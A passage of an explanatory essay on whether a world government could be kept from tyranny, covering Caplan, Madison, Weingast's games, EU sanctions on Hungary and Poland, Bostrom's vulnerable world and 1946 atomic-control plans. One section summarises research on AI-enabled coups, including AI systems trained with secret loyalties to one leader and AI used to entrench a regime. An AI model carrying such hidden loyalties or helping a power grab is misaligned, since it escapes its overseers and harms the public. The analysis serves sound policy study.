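Somin takes part of his case from the economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. A totalitarian government tries to control almost every part of its people's lives. In a 2005 summary of the chapter on Econlib, Caplan says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

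Caplan thinks rival states helped to end totalitarian rule in other ways too. They gave refuge to people who escaped and let everyone else compare their own country with others. East Germans could watch West German television, and Soviet leaders knew that their economy was falling behind. Neither effect is reliable. North Korea has survived since 1948 next to a much richer and freer country, and has passed power from father to son twice.

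In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. In his chapter, he puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He admits these are guesses, but they show how much of his fear depends on a world government having no rival countries. He also warns that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes might bring about a greater one.

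On Caplan's figures, a world government would be worth the risk only if it cut the chance of equally bad disasters by about 25 percentage points over the same period. Someone who shares Craig's fear of nuclear weapons could think it would, since a steady 0.5% yearly chance of nuclear war makes one almost certain within a thousand years. The comparison then depends on whether a nuclear war would be as bad as a permanent tyranny, given that the survivors of a war might rebuild.

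### Does size breed despotism?

Evidence from modern states suggests that size itself does not make governments despotic. Gerring, Maguire and Jaeger (2018), in *A general theory of power concentration*, compared most sovereign states, going back to the nineteenth century, on many measures of how authority is shared, and found that more populous states concentrated it less. They attribute this to diversity and trust, presumably because a large population contains more groups that want to run their own affairs and are wary of a distant centre.

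Two years earlier, in a working paper with the same title, Gerring, Jaeger and Maguire (2016) had reported the opposite, that more populous polities concentrate authority more. They explained this by efficiency and trust. The reversal is a reason for caution, especially because both explanations include trust. A later book by Gerring and Wouter Veenendaal, *Population and Politics* (2020), supports the published version. Most of its tests, including comparisons between American states and localities, link larger populations to less concentrated power.

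However, a world state could leave many decisions to its provinces and still be a dictatorship. In China, local governments do most of the public spending, but a single party appoints their leaders and allows no opposition.

Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, scored how autocratic 31 premodern polities were, some at several dates, for a total of 40 cases. Since many of these polities left few written records, the team relied heavily on buildings and art. A central palace or monuments to a ruler counted towards autocracy, while an open council hall or a large public square counted against it. They combined 27 such signs into an index from 0 to 6, with up to 4 points for the concentration of power and up to 2 for the exclusion of ordinary people. They then tested how well other features of each society predicted its score.

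| Feature of the society | Share of the variation in autocracy it explains |
|---|---|
| Time since farming began in the region | 5% (not statistically significant) |
| Population | 11% |
| Levels of government | 17% |
| Reliance on external funds | 54% |

External funds are revenue a ruler can get without the general population's cooperation, from sources such as silver mines, trade routes, slave estates and plunder. Rulers who live on taxes have to bargain with taxpayers and may have to offer them a share in decisions. Larger societies were slightly more autocratic, but size explained very little of the difference between societies. Monte Albán, a city in southern Mexico, kept a fairly collective government for more than a thousand years.

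The sample has only 40 cases, and seven of them come from Rome. The researchers scored the societies they specialised in, all of them in the Americas, Europe and Asia. The link between funding and autocracy could also run the other way, if strong rulers are better able to seize mines and trade routes. Still, a government's source of funding is a better guide to tyranny than its size alone. A world government that had to collect taxes from its citizens would be safer than one that owned the world's oil, seabed minerals or data centres.

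### The case of a state with no neighbours

Koenig-Archibugi used machine learning to predict that a democratic world state would last about as long as the average democracy. He trained a program on data from nearly two hundred countries, covering features such as income, inequality, religion and language, and whether and when democracy broke down. The program identified the combinations of features that best predicted democracy's survival. He then gave it the features of a hypothetical state containing everyone on Earth.

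The result is a good answer to anyone who thinks the world is too poor or too divided to stay democratic. It does much less to address the fears of Kant, Somin and Caplan, because every country in the data had neighbours. To estimate the effect of having no outsiders, a statistical model would need to compare governments with and without them. No government has ever ruled without outsiders, so adding more countries or centuries would not help. The world's population is also nearly six times India's, which is beyond the range of the model's data.

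Isolated states are the nearest substitute for a world government. Tokugawa Japan had few dealings with foreigners, and its unelected rulers kept power until foreign warships arrived. That fits Caplan's account, but Japan had no democracy to lose, so the case shows only that isolation can preserve an existing autocracy, not that it would create one.

### Schmookler and the anarchists

Schmookler defended central government in the journal of Earth First!, a radical environmental movement. *Debate in the Earth First! Journal about 'The Parable of the Tribes'* collects the exchange, which began in 1985 when the journal's editor, writing as Australopithecus, reviewed Schmookler's book. Several readers were anarchists, who regard the state as the source of oppression. The novelist Edward Abbey wrote that a world government with supreme power "suggests a planetary tyranny".

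Schmookler replied that centralisation can mean either that some members of a society have far more power than others, or that the people create a central agency to do certain jobs while keeping the final say. He accused his critics of treating any such agency as a tyranny. Since he traced tyranny to an uncontrolled struggle for power, he proposed a government strong enough to control that struggle and limited enough not to join it. He conceded that the United States was deeply flawed, but thought its constitution had protected Americans fairly well from madmen and criminals for 200 years.

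Christoph Manes, a scholar of Norse literature, answered that Schmookler had missed the main harm. Manes argued that any central government, however fair, must exploit nature because it needs roads, weapons and factories. Schmookler pointed out that herders with no state had turned much of the Middle East into desert by overgrazing. He also asked who would stop a polluting steel company if no government could.

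Schmookler admitted that a world government could become a tyranny from which nobody could escape, and said he would prefer collective security with a small international peacekeeping force. He would accept a stronger central power within a region, because a tyranny there would be less catastrophic. He thought collective security could work only if even the strongest state had very little military power compared with all the others combined. Nuclear weapons make that condition hard to meet, so his safer alternative would require far more disarmament than the world has achieved.

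### How AI could make a tyranny last

Every tyrant so far has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to stop reform, but the special forces that were supposed to storm the Russian parliament building refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Surveillance also takes many people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of about 16 million, or one for every 180 people. At that rate a world government would need about 45 million staff, and would have to pay and trust them all.

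AI could reduce this dependence. Autonomous weapons would fire on a crowd when soldiers might refuse, and software could read everyone's messages. If machines also did most of the work, a government could live on what they produced, much as an ancient ruler lived on a silver mine. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They think ordinary people could lose that influence without anyone seizing power, as one organisation after another replaced its staff with cheaper machines. Norway is encouraging because it has remained a democracy despite its enormous oil income, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and its government still needs its people's work.

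Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A president or company head could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The people who train such systems could also give them a secret loyalty, which later systems might inherit if AI helped to build them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else could. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists similar dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), including swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and personalised propaganda. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so these are arguments about what the technology would allow. They make Waltz's warning more serious, because a world authority that controlled the strongest AI would be a very valuable prize.

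The deaths of leaders softened Soviet and Chinese rule, and AI might also remove this weakness. Caplan had already suggested that future rulers might live much longer and screen their successors for loyalty. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that a regime could store a detailed record of its aims in many digital copies and use AI systems to keep checking that officials still followed them. They concluded that such an institution could last for millions of years if the world's main powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) similarly argues that AI could fix a society's values for an extremely long time.

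Durability matters so much because it helps determine how much time the world would spend under tyranny. Suppose a democratic world government has a chance a of becoming a tyranny each year, and a tyranny has a chance b of ending each year. Over the long run, the world would spend a fraction a/(a + b) of its time under tyranny.

| | Tyranny has a 2% chance of ending each year | Tyranny has a 0.1% chance of ending each year |
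|---|---|---|
| Democracy has a 1% chance of failing each year | 33% | 91% |
| Democracy has a 0.2% chance of failing each year | 9% | 67% |

Making democracy five times less likely to fail helps a great deal if tyrannies are short, but if they last very long, the world still spends two-thirds of its time under them. Koenig-Archibugi's evidence concerns how often democracies fail, whereas Caplan and the writers on lock-in worry mainly about how rarely a world tyranny would end.

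Keeping the world divided would not remove the danger. Rival states have a strong reason to automate their armies and economies before their competitors do, and each could become a more durable dictatorship as a result. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that totalitarians might capture the global bodies that monitor and enforce controls on dangerous technology. It considers a permanent totalitarian regime unlikely, but likely enough to take seriously.

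Developers could try to give AI systems something like a soldier's ability to refuse orders. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that seizing power has always required, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. This safeguard depends on who controls training, because anyone able to retrain the model could remove it.

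## How could power be checked if no state stood outside the order?

Schmookler thought the struggle for power continues inside societies, so a government that ends the fighting may still leave people at the mercy of whoever won. He borrowed a comparison from the English philosopher John Locke, who said that people who submit to an absolute ruler for protection from each other are guarding against polecats and foxes while trusting themselves to a lion.

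Schmookler's remedy was justice, which he saw as a restraint on power. In his view, nobody should use power to benefit themselves at the expense of the whole society, and people should settle conflicts by a principle that would benefit everyone in the long run, regardless of who is stronger. He did not expect rulers to restrain themselves. Because it usually takes power to control power, he wanted governments whose parts check each other. Under a single global order, there would be no foreign states to help, so all the checks would have to come from inside.

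### Madison's design

James Madison, the leading designer of the US Constitution, explained how a government could check itself. In *Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay supporting ratification, he wrote that the framers had to "first enable the government to control the governed" and then make it control itself. *51st Federalist*, a commentary from the University of Utah, connects the first task with the 1786 rebellion in Massachusetts.

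Madison thought that elections were the main control on a government but that experience had shown the need for others. He wanted the officials in each branch to have the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. A president who values his authority will veto bills that reduce it, and senators who value theirs will reject some of his appointments. Officials can check one another in this way without being public-spirited. The Constitution also divided power between the national government and the states, so that each level could resist the other.

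The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that political parties soon undermined the US separation of powers. Members of Congress usually defend a president of their own party, so the branches check each other mainly when different parties control them. A world party that won every branch of a world government would face the same weak checks.

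In *Federalist 10* (1787), Madison argued that a majority is less likely to oppress everyone else in a large republic than in a small one. A large republic contains more interests and religions, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppression and would find it harder to act together. This is almost the opposite of Kant's view that laws weaken as a state grows. By Madison's reasoning, a world republic should be very safe, since no country has a fifth of the world's people and no religion has a third.

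Variety protects people only if their divisions cut across each other. The United States had many churches and trades in 1860, but slavery split it in two, and a conflict between rich and poor countries might split the world in the same way. And if, as Madison argued, a vast population finds it hard to unite for oppression, it will also find it hard to unite against an oppressive government.

### Deudney's unions between anarchy and hierarchy

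In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), Daniel Deudney described an alternative to both anarchy and a ruler above the states. He called it negarchy, an arrangement where the members of a union restrain both each other and their common government. His example is the United States from 1787 to 1861. He thinks a theory of security has to deal with despotism at home as well as war from abroad, and that realism deals only with war.

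The American union divided control of armed force. The president commanded the army, but only Congress could declare war, and it could not fund the army for more than two years at a time. The states appointed the officers of their militias and trained the men. In *Federalist 46*, Madison estimated that the country could support a federal army of 25,000 or 30,000 men at most. He put the militia at nearly half a million armed citizens under officers they had chosen, so a president would have needed the states' help to crush them.

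Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) sets out the more general theory, as described in a review for Carnegie Council. People are secure when something restrains violence. The restraint may come from their surroundings, such as a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons, or they may have to build it themselves. As weapons improve, natural restraints fail and people have to build artificial ones over larger areas.

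Deudney wants states to bind each other through strict control of nuclear weapons, without creating a world state with its own arsenal. He calls nuclear weapons intrinsically despotic, because one leader can decide to use them within minutes and the people who would die have no say. A world government that kept such weapons to enforce peace would have the same defect.

The American example is only partly encouraging, since it ended in civil war after 74 years. The peace had also depended on a bargain over slavery. From 1820 Congress kept the number of free and slave states roughly equal so that the South could block laws in the Senate, until California's admission in 1850 ended the balance. A constitution is self-enforcing when its limits on rulers last because those able to break them expect to lose by trying. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, conclude that American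 constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery.

### Why the untouched group stays out

The political scientist Barry Weingast used a game to explain when rulers respect limits in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). Suppose a country has two groups, each with a payoff of 8, and the ruler can take 6 from one of them. Resisting costs a group 1, and it stops the ruler only if both groups resist. The table gives the robbed group's payoff first and the untouched group's second.

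| | Untouched group resists | Untouched group stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Robbed group resists | 7, 7 | 1, 8 |
| Robbed group submits | 2, 7 | 2, 8 |

The untouched group gets 8 by staying out and 7 by resisting, whatever the robbed group does. The robbed group knows this and submits, because resisting alone would leave it with 1 instead of 2. The ruler keeps the 6 he took, although the two groups could have stopped him by resisting together, which would have left each with 7.

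The result can change if the groups and the ruler meet every year. Suppose each year counts for a fraction w of the year before it. The untouched group expects that if it stays out now, nobody will help it later, and the ruler will rob it every year from then on. Helping gives it 7 now and 8 in every later year, while staying out gives it 8 now and 2 in every later year. By helping, it gives up 1 now to gain 6 a year from next year, and that gain is worth 6w/(1 − w) today. The gain is worth at least 1 whenever w is at least 1/7, so even a rather short-sighted group will help, and a ruler who foresees this will leave both groups alone.

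This solution depends on the untouched group's fear that it will be next. If w is 0.9, a 2% chance of being next is enough to make it help. But if the ruler shares the loot, giving the untouched group 2 of the 6 every year, it will help only if it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that he will turn on it instead. Weingast thought that groups would find it hard to solve this problem without a common guide, because a ruler can treat them differently. From the 1890s until 1965, governments in the American South kept most black citizens from voting, and most white voters went along with it.

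### A line that both groups recognise

Citizens may also disagree about what counts as an abuse. If one group objects only to taxes above 10% and the other only to taxes above 20%, the ruler can charge 15% and provoke only the first group. A constitution can help by setting one public limit. When the ruler exceeds it, each group knows that the other has noticed and expects the other to act. Game theorists call such a limit a focal point, a choice people converge on because they expect others to choose it.

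The more dangerous rebellion is, the more confident a group must be that the other will help. In the game above, the robbed group should resist if it thinks the chance of getting help is more than one in six. If the ruler punishes a failed uprising so severely that it costs 10 instead of 1, the chance has to be more than two in three.

Weingast's main historical case is the English revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s Charles II attacked the power of the Whigs, while the rival party, the Tories, largely supported him. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories as well. Leading men of both parties invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to intervene, James fled, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 listed what a king could no longer do. This fits the game well, including the Tories' change of mind once they became victims. However, William brought a Dutch army of roughly 15,000. Under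 a single global order, people who had agreed on the line would have to defend it without a foreign ally.

People can agree on a limit to power that is unjust. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* argues that the American rule against taking private property without compensation gave citizens a focal point for joint resistance and made politics less threatening to property owners, notably those who owned slaves. Such a bargain would be unjust by Schmookler's standard. He followed the philosopher John Rawls in asking what rules people would choose if they did not know what position they would hold, and nobody would accept slavery if they might be the slave.

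Agreeing on a line the ruler must not cross doesn't help if the ruler can defeat both groups together. Each group would then get a payoff of 1 by resisting and 2 by submitting, however much it cared about the future. Automated armies could put a world government in that position.

### How long do constitutions last?

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that half of the national constitutions written since 1789 lasted less than about 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if many groups had helped to write them and if they were detailed and fairly easy to amend.

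Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within 16 years. If they kept failing at a constant rate, only about 1% would survive a century. The rate probably falls as a constitution grows older, but a world constitution would first have to survive its early years.

These figures don't measure how often freedom ends. France replaced its constitution in 1958 and remained a democracy, while Stalin's 1936 constitution lasted 41 years and promised free speech that nobody had. Like Koenig-Archibugi's data on democracies, the figures also come entirely from countries with neighbours, which a single global order would not have.

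According to Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions*, Weingast and Sonia Mittal identify three conditions for a stable constitution. They argue that citizens will support a coup if they fear that a government threatens their lives or property, so the constitution must limit what a government can do enough to make losing an election bearable. Citizens must also agree on those limits, and the rules must be able to adapt when circumstances change.

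Making a constitution easier to adapt can weaken its limits on power. Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to replace the constitution without a single opposition vote. It did so in 2011 and has since amended the new one more than a dozen times, often to its own advantage. A world constitution that was easy to amend would be open to the same tactic, but one that was very hard to amend might fail in a crisis.

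### What the European Union did about Hungary and Poland

Members of the European Union have promised each other to remain democracies under the rule of law, and Article 7 of the EU treaty sets out how they can enforce that promise. Four-fifths of the governments can declare a clear risk that a member will seriously breach the union's values. If all the other governments agree that it has committed a serious and persistent breach, a weighted majority can then suspend some of its rights, including its vote.

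The European Commission, the union's executive, began the procedure against Poland in December 2017 over laws that gave the ruling party control of the courts. The European Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018. The Polish and Hungarian governments each promised to veto any punishment of the other, so neither could lose its vote. The other governments held hearings for years but never even voted on whether there was a clear risk.

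The union had more success withholding money, which a weighted majority of member governments can do. Under a rule in force since 2021, they froze 6.3 billion euros of Hungary's funds in December 2022, and the Commission held back a good deal more for related reasons. The EU's Court of Justice also fined Poland a million euros a day from October 2021 until it changed its system for disciplining judges. Poland abolished the disputed disciplinary chamber in 2022 but left most of its other changes in place.

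Voters did more than either procedure to check the Polish and Hungarian governments. Poland's ruling party lost its majority in October 2023. In 2024 the Commission unblocked up to 137 billion euros and ended the Article 7 case, although the new government had not yet been able to pass most of its promised reforms. In Hungary, Orbán stayed in office until April 2026, when the opposition party Tisza won a two-thirds majority. Its leader, Péter Magyar, had promised to recover the frozen money, so the sanctions probably helped him.

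The people deciding on sanctions also had other interests. In December 2023 the Commission released about 10 billion euros to Hungary, one day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had made the required court reforms, but the European Parliament suspected a political deal and sued. The governments of Hungary and Poland had complained for years that Brussels applied its standards selectively. In terms of Weingast's game, states will not reliably defend a common line if they need the offender's vote on something else.

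### Strong enough to enforce, weak enough to restrain

The EU was trying to discipline its members, but a world order would also need members able to discipline the centre. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) argue in *Self-Enforcing Federalism* that every federation faces both problems, because the national government may overwhelm the member governments and the members may leave the work to others. Tighter limits on the centre usually make it easier for members to shirk, while a centre with more power over shirkers can also take more for itself.

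The first question is whether states need a centre at all. Suppose each state can contribute 1 a year to common defence, and each unit contributed produces benefits worth 1.1, shared equally among all the states. If any state stops contributing, all the others stop for good. States give each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before. Cooperation then gives each state a net 0.1 a year, worth 1 in total today. In a group of 11, a state that stops contributing still gets its share of the benefits from the other ten this year, which is also worth 1, and nothing afterwards. In a larger group that share is worth slightly more than 1, so cooperation collapses.

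With benefits of 1.2 per unit, however, a group of any size could cooperate without a central authority. Whether states need a world authority therefore depends partly on how valuable common defence is and whether they can see who is cheating. If they need one, they also have to decide how to control its forces, money and legal powers.

### Who would command the common force?

Suppose the force has ten regional contingents. Each contingent's commanders would carry out a justified order with 90% probability and an abusive one with 20% probability, deciding independently of the other contingents. The chance that an operation goes ahead depends on how many contingents must agree.

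| Rule | Justified operation goes ahead | Abusive operation goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One contingent's commanders decide for all | 90% | 20% |
| Seven of the ten must agree | 99% | 0.1% |
| All ten must agree | 35% | almost never |

Requiring seven contingents to agree works better than a single command on both counts. Requiring unanimity would make abuse almost impossible, but it would also prevent about two-thirds of justified operations, which is roughly what happened with Article 7. The seven-contingent rule loses its advantage if the contingents do not decide independently. If one great power controlled seven of them, the figures would return to 90% and 20%.

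Shared command is also slow. An aggressor might seize its neighbour in a few days, before seven regions had agreed to act. The order could let a small force respond at once and require wider consent for it to continue after a fixed number of days, but a commander might use those days to secure his own position.

### Should members keep their own arms?

Armed members could resist a world government that broke its limits. Schmookler noticed that political rights have often spread when weapons did. In ancient Egypt, chariots and armour that few could afford widened inequality, while in Greek cities the shift to infantry with cheaper equipment helped democracy. He feared that expensive modern weapons could reverse this trend.

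Members that kept their arms could also attack each other, so the common force would have to be strong enough to defeat the strongest member. It would also have to be weak enough that, even with that member's help, it could not defeat all the others together. Let M be the strongest member's forces, T the forces of all the members together, and F the common force. Then F must be greater than M, and F + M must be less than T − M. Both conditions can hold only if M is less than a third of T.

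A common force would have to be stronger than any one member but weaker, even with that member's help, than all the others combined. If ten members have 10 units of strength each, the force can be anything between 10 and 80 units. If one member has 40 of the 100 units, no force would work, because it would have to be both larger than 40 and smaller than 20. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States accounted for about 37% of world military spending in 2024. Spending is only a rough measure of strength, but the figure suggests that the strongest countries would have to disarm considerably before the others could safely create such a force. Nuclear weapons make the calculation much less useful, because a state with a few of them can deter a far larger army.

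Even in a well-balanced order, members with armies could still bully small neighbours before help arrived. They could also fight to leave, as the southern American states did in 1861.

### Could members leave?

A right to secede discourages a central government from exploiting its members. De Figueiredo and Weingast show in their model that the centre takes more from the states as leaving becomes harder, and that it takes different amounts from different states. They also assume that states find it harder to leave a centre that is better at providing common goods. Founders therefore have to weigh the benefits of a more capable centre against the states' weaker position in later bargaining with it.

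Britain left the European Union peacefully in 2020, under a clause that gives a departing member time to negotiate terms. Its departure did not threaten the other members' survival. But a state that left a global order could begin to build weapons, and its neighbours would want to arm too. The right to leave would bring back the commitment problem the order was supposed to solve.

A possible compromise would let states leave every part of the order except the ban on aggression and the inspection of their weapons. That would protect them against unfair taxes or unwanted laws, but not against the most dangerous kind of tyrant, one who controlled the inspectors and the common force.

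### Narrow powers, independent courts and money from members

Narrow powers would make a world government less worth seizing, and Schmookler's theory of justice suggests where those powers should stop. He thought justice applied where societies affect each other, and that governing everything else in its name would take away their responsibility for their own lives. Such limits tend to loosen, though. In 1942 the US Supreme Court allowed Congress to limit the wheat that a farmer grew to feed his own animals, because his choice could affect trade between the states. A world government could similarly argue that almost any factory or laboratory might help someone prepare for war. Sometimes it would be right, so a very strict limit would prevent it from stopping some real threats.

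Independent courts would prevent the centre from judging its own case. These courts may not need soldiers to enforce their rulings. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that law can work without a central enforcer if an institution states clearly what counts as a violation and ordinary people then punish violators, for instance by refusing to deal with them. Their theory requires the rules to be stable, open, clear and universal, because people join in punishing only if they expect others to do so. They admit they do not yet know how to build such an order where none exists.

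Courts also have to act quickly. In 2012 Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. The EU's court ruled against it before the end of the year, but by then the government had filled many of the posts, and most of the judges it had forced out did not return to them. When Poland tried to force about a third of its Supreme Court judges to retire in 2018, the EU's court ordered it to suspend the change while the case continued, and the judges returned. A world court with the power to suspend the global order's decisions could stop an abuse early, but it could also delay the defence of a state under attack. The order might therefore let its forces repel an invasion before a court reviewed their actions, but require a court's permission before they acted against a state that had not invaded anyone.

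If the centre depended on its members for money, it would have to keep their consent, but they could also leave it short of funds, as late payers now do to the United Nations. A large state planning a war would have a particular reason to stop paying. Members could reduce this danger by giving the common force a two-year reserve and requiring a new vote to refill it, much as Congress must regularly renew the American army's funds. A commander who broke the rules would then run out of money, but he would have two years to look for another source.

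## Can a dangerous technology be controlled worldwide without a world government?

States might not need a world army or parliament if they could jointly control the few technologies that threaten everyone. They have tried this with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The results range from almost complete success to a failure to prevent a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

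### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care.

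Atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and somebody would have used such a bomb. Governments might have banned glass and searched homes for it, but many cities would still have been destroyed.

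Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

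| Type | What goes wrong | Imagined example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups gain the means of mass destruction | A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type-2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | A first strike that safely disarms the enemy | Global governance |
| Type-2b | Very many people each do a little harm, which adds up | Emissions that warm the planet by 15 to 20°C | Global governance |
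| Type-0 | Inventors cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | More caution beforehand |

Policing would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a new invention lets anyone cause mass destruction, and one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, wants to. If the police stop 99% of them, 80 succeed. To bring the expected number below one, the police must stop about 99.99%. Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers. A single country that refused to take part, perhaps out of respect for privacy, could endanger all the others.

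### Objections to the hypothesis

The hypothesis is very hard to refute, because it sets no date and a long run of harmless inventions would not rule out a black ball later. Bostrom calls it an open question, and thinks only that nobody should be confident it is false.

Defences may also improve as fast as weapons do. Better vaccines and air filters might protect people from an engineered disease without surveillance. Bostrom wants researchers to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but he doubts this is enough where destruction stays easier than defence, as it may with nuclear weapons.

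The remedy could also be worse than the danger. Bostrom concedes that universal surveillance would help despots and that a world government could bring the kind of lasting tyranny that Caplan feared. He does not decide whether the benefits outweigh these risks. Surveillance would also be difficult in practice. If software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would face 800,000 false alarms daily.

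Bostrom argues that governments may act too late if they wait for a specific danger to appear, because negotiations can take decades, while a laboratory might publish a dangerous method with only days of warning. He suggests that governments could build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he admits that this would make oppression easier.

His argument requires only a reliable way to settle the few disputes that could devastate civilisation, not a world state, and he notes that one dominant superpower would be enough. So it matters a good deal whether independent states can control a single technology by agreement.

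### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The United States proposed very strong international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it had the only atomic bombs. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union before an arms race began. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and the State Department then asked a committee under the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to prepare an American policy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the experts who did most of the work, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

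The experts thought that inspection alone would fail. The same uranium and the same plants can supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. The report therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run all the mines, refineries and plants that made bomb material, and do the weapons research itself. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the authority had treated to make it unusable in bombs. (Scientists later learned that such treatment does not work.) International ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise, because any nationally run uranium mine would be a violation in itself.

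The authority would spread its plants across several countries. If the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no state would have a long lead over the rest. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement rather than immediate punishment. A seizure would warn the other states, which could then decide how to respond.

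### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and altered it. He told the commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). His version promised violators swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and barred Security Council members from vetoing the punishment. He also left mining and refining to private companies, under the authority's supervision.

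Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative five days later. All countries would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees would oversee the exchange of scientific information and compliance, but they would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

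The Otago Daily Times' *SOVIET'S PROPOSAL* (1946) objected that the Soviet proposal was a ban without simultaneous inspection or sanctions, unless the Security Council agreed to them. Gromyko replied that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*, a newspaper report from that August. He said that only cooperation between nations, not inspection, could guarantee peace.

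### Why the order of steps defeated both plans

Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. The United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Gromyko's sequence was just as one-sided in the Soviet Union's favor, since the Americans would have destroyed their bombs first and then had to trust a very secretive government not to build any.

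Splitting a deal into small steps can sometimes solve this problem. Suppose each side loses 4 by making its concession and gains 10 from the other's, so a completed exchange leaves both better off by 6. If one side concedes everything first, the other can give nothing in return and gain 10 instead of 6. If they exchange a tenth at a time, a side that is cheated loses only 0.4 on that step.

Atomic concessions were hard to divide in this way. Once American planners had a map of Soviet mines and laboratories, they could keep it and use it to choose targets. Part of the American advantage was also knowledge, which would remain even if every bomb were destroyed. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the difficulty as a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would probably have seemed a threat to the Soviet Union's survival.

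Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered far less. As Wallace and others pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the remaining members could go to war against it without anyone's vote. By then neither the American nor the Soviet government expected to succeed, and both were negotiating largely for propaganda. The commission approved the American principles in late December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed the plan.

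American overconfidence had also weakened support for international control. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote as late as 1948 that the industrial contest with the Soviet Union was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year. The two countries had more than 100 bombs between them by then and more than 10,000 by 1959.

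Zaidi and Dafoe argue that a frightening technology and a recent catastrophe turned a radical proposal into official policy, but that much of its support was shallow. They think the plan faced so many obstacles that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome, so it is poor evidence that international ownership can never work. Still, the dispute over who goes first would arise again with any weapon that one side already has.

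### Four agreements compared

After 1946 governments reached several less ambitious agreements, which people now drafting plans for AI often use as models.

| Agreement | What it bans | How members check | Who punishes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons for all members except five | International inspectors account for nuclear material | The Security Council, subject to veto | Nine states have the weapons, far fewer than many expected |
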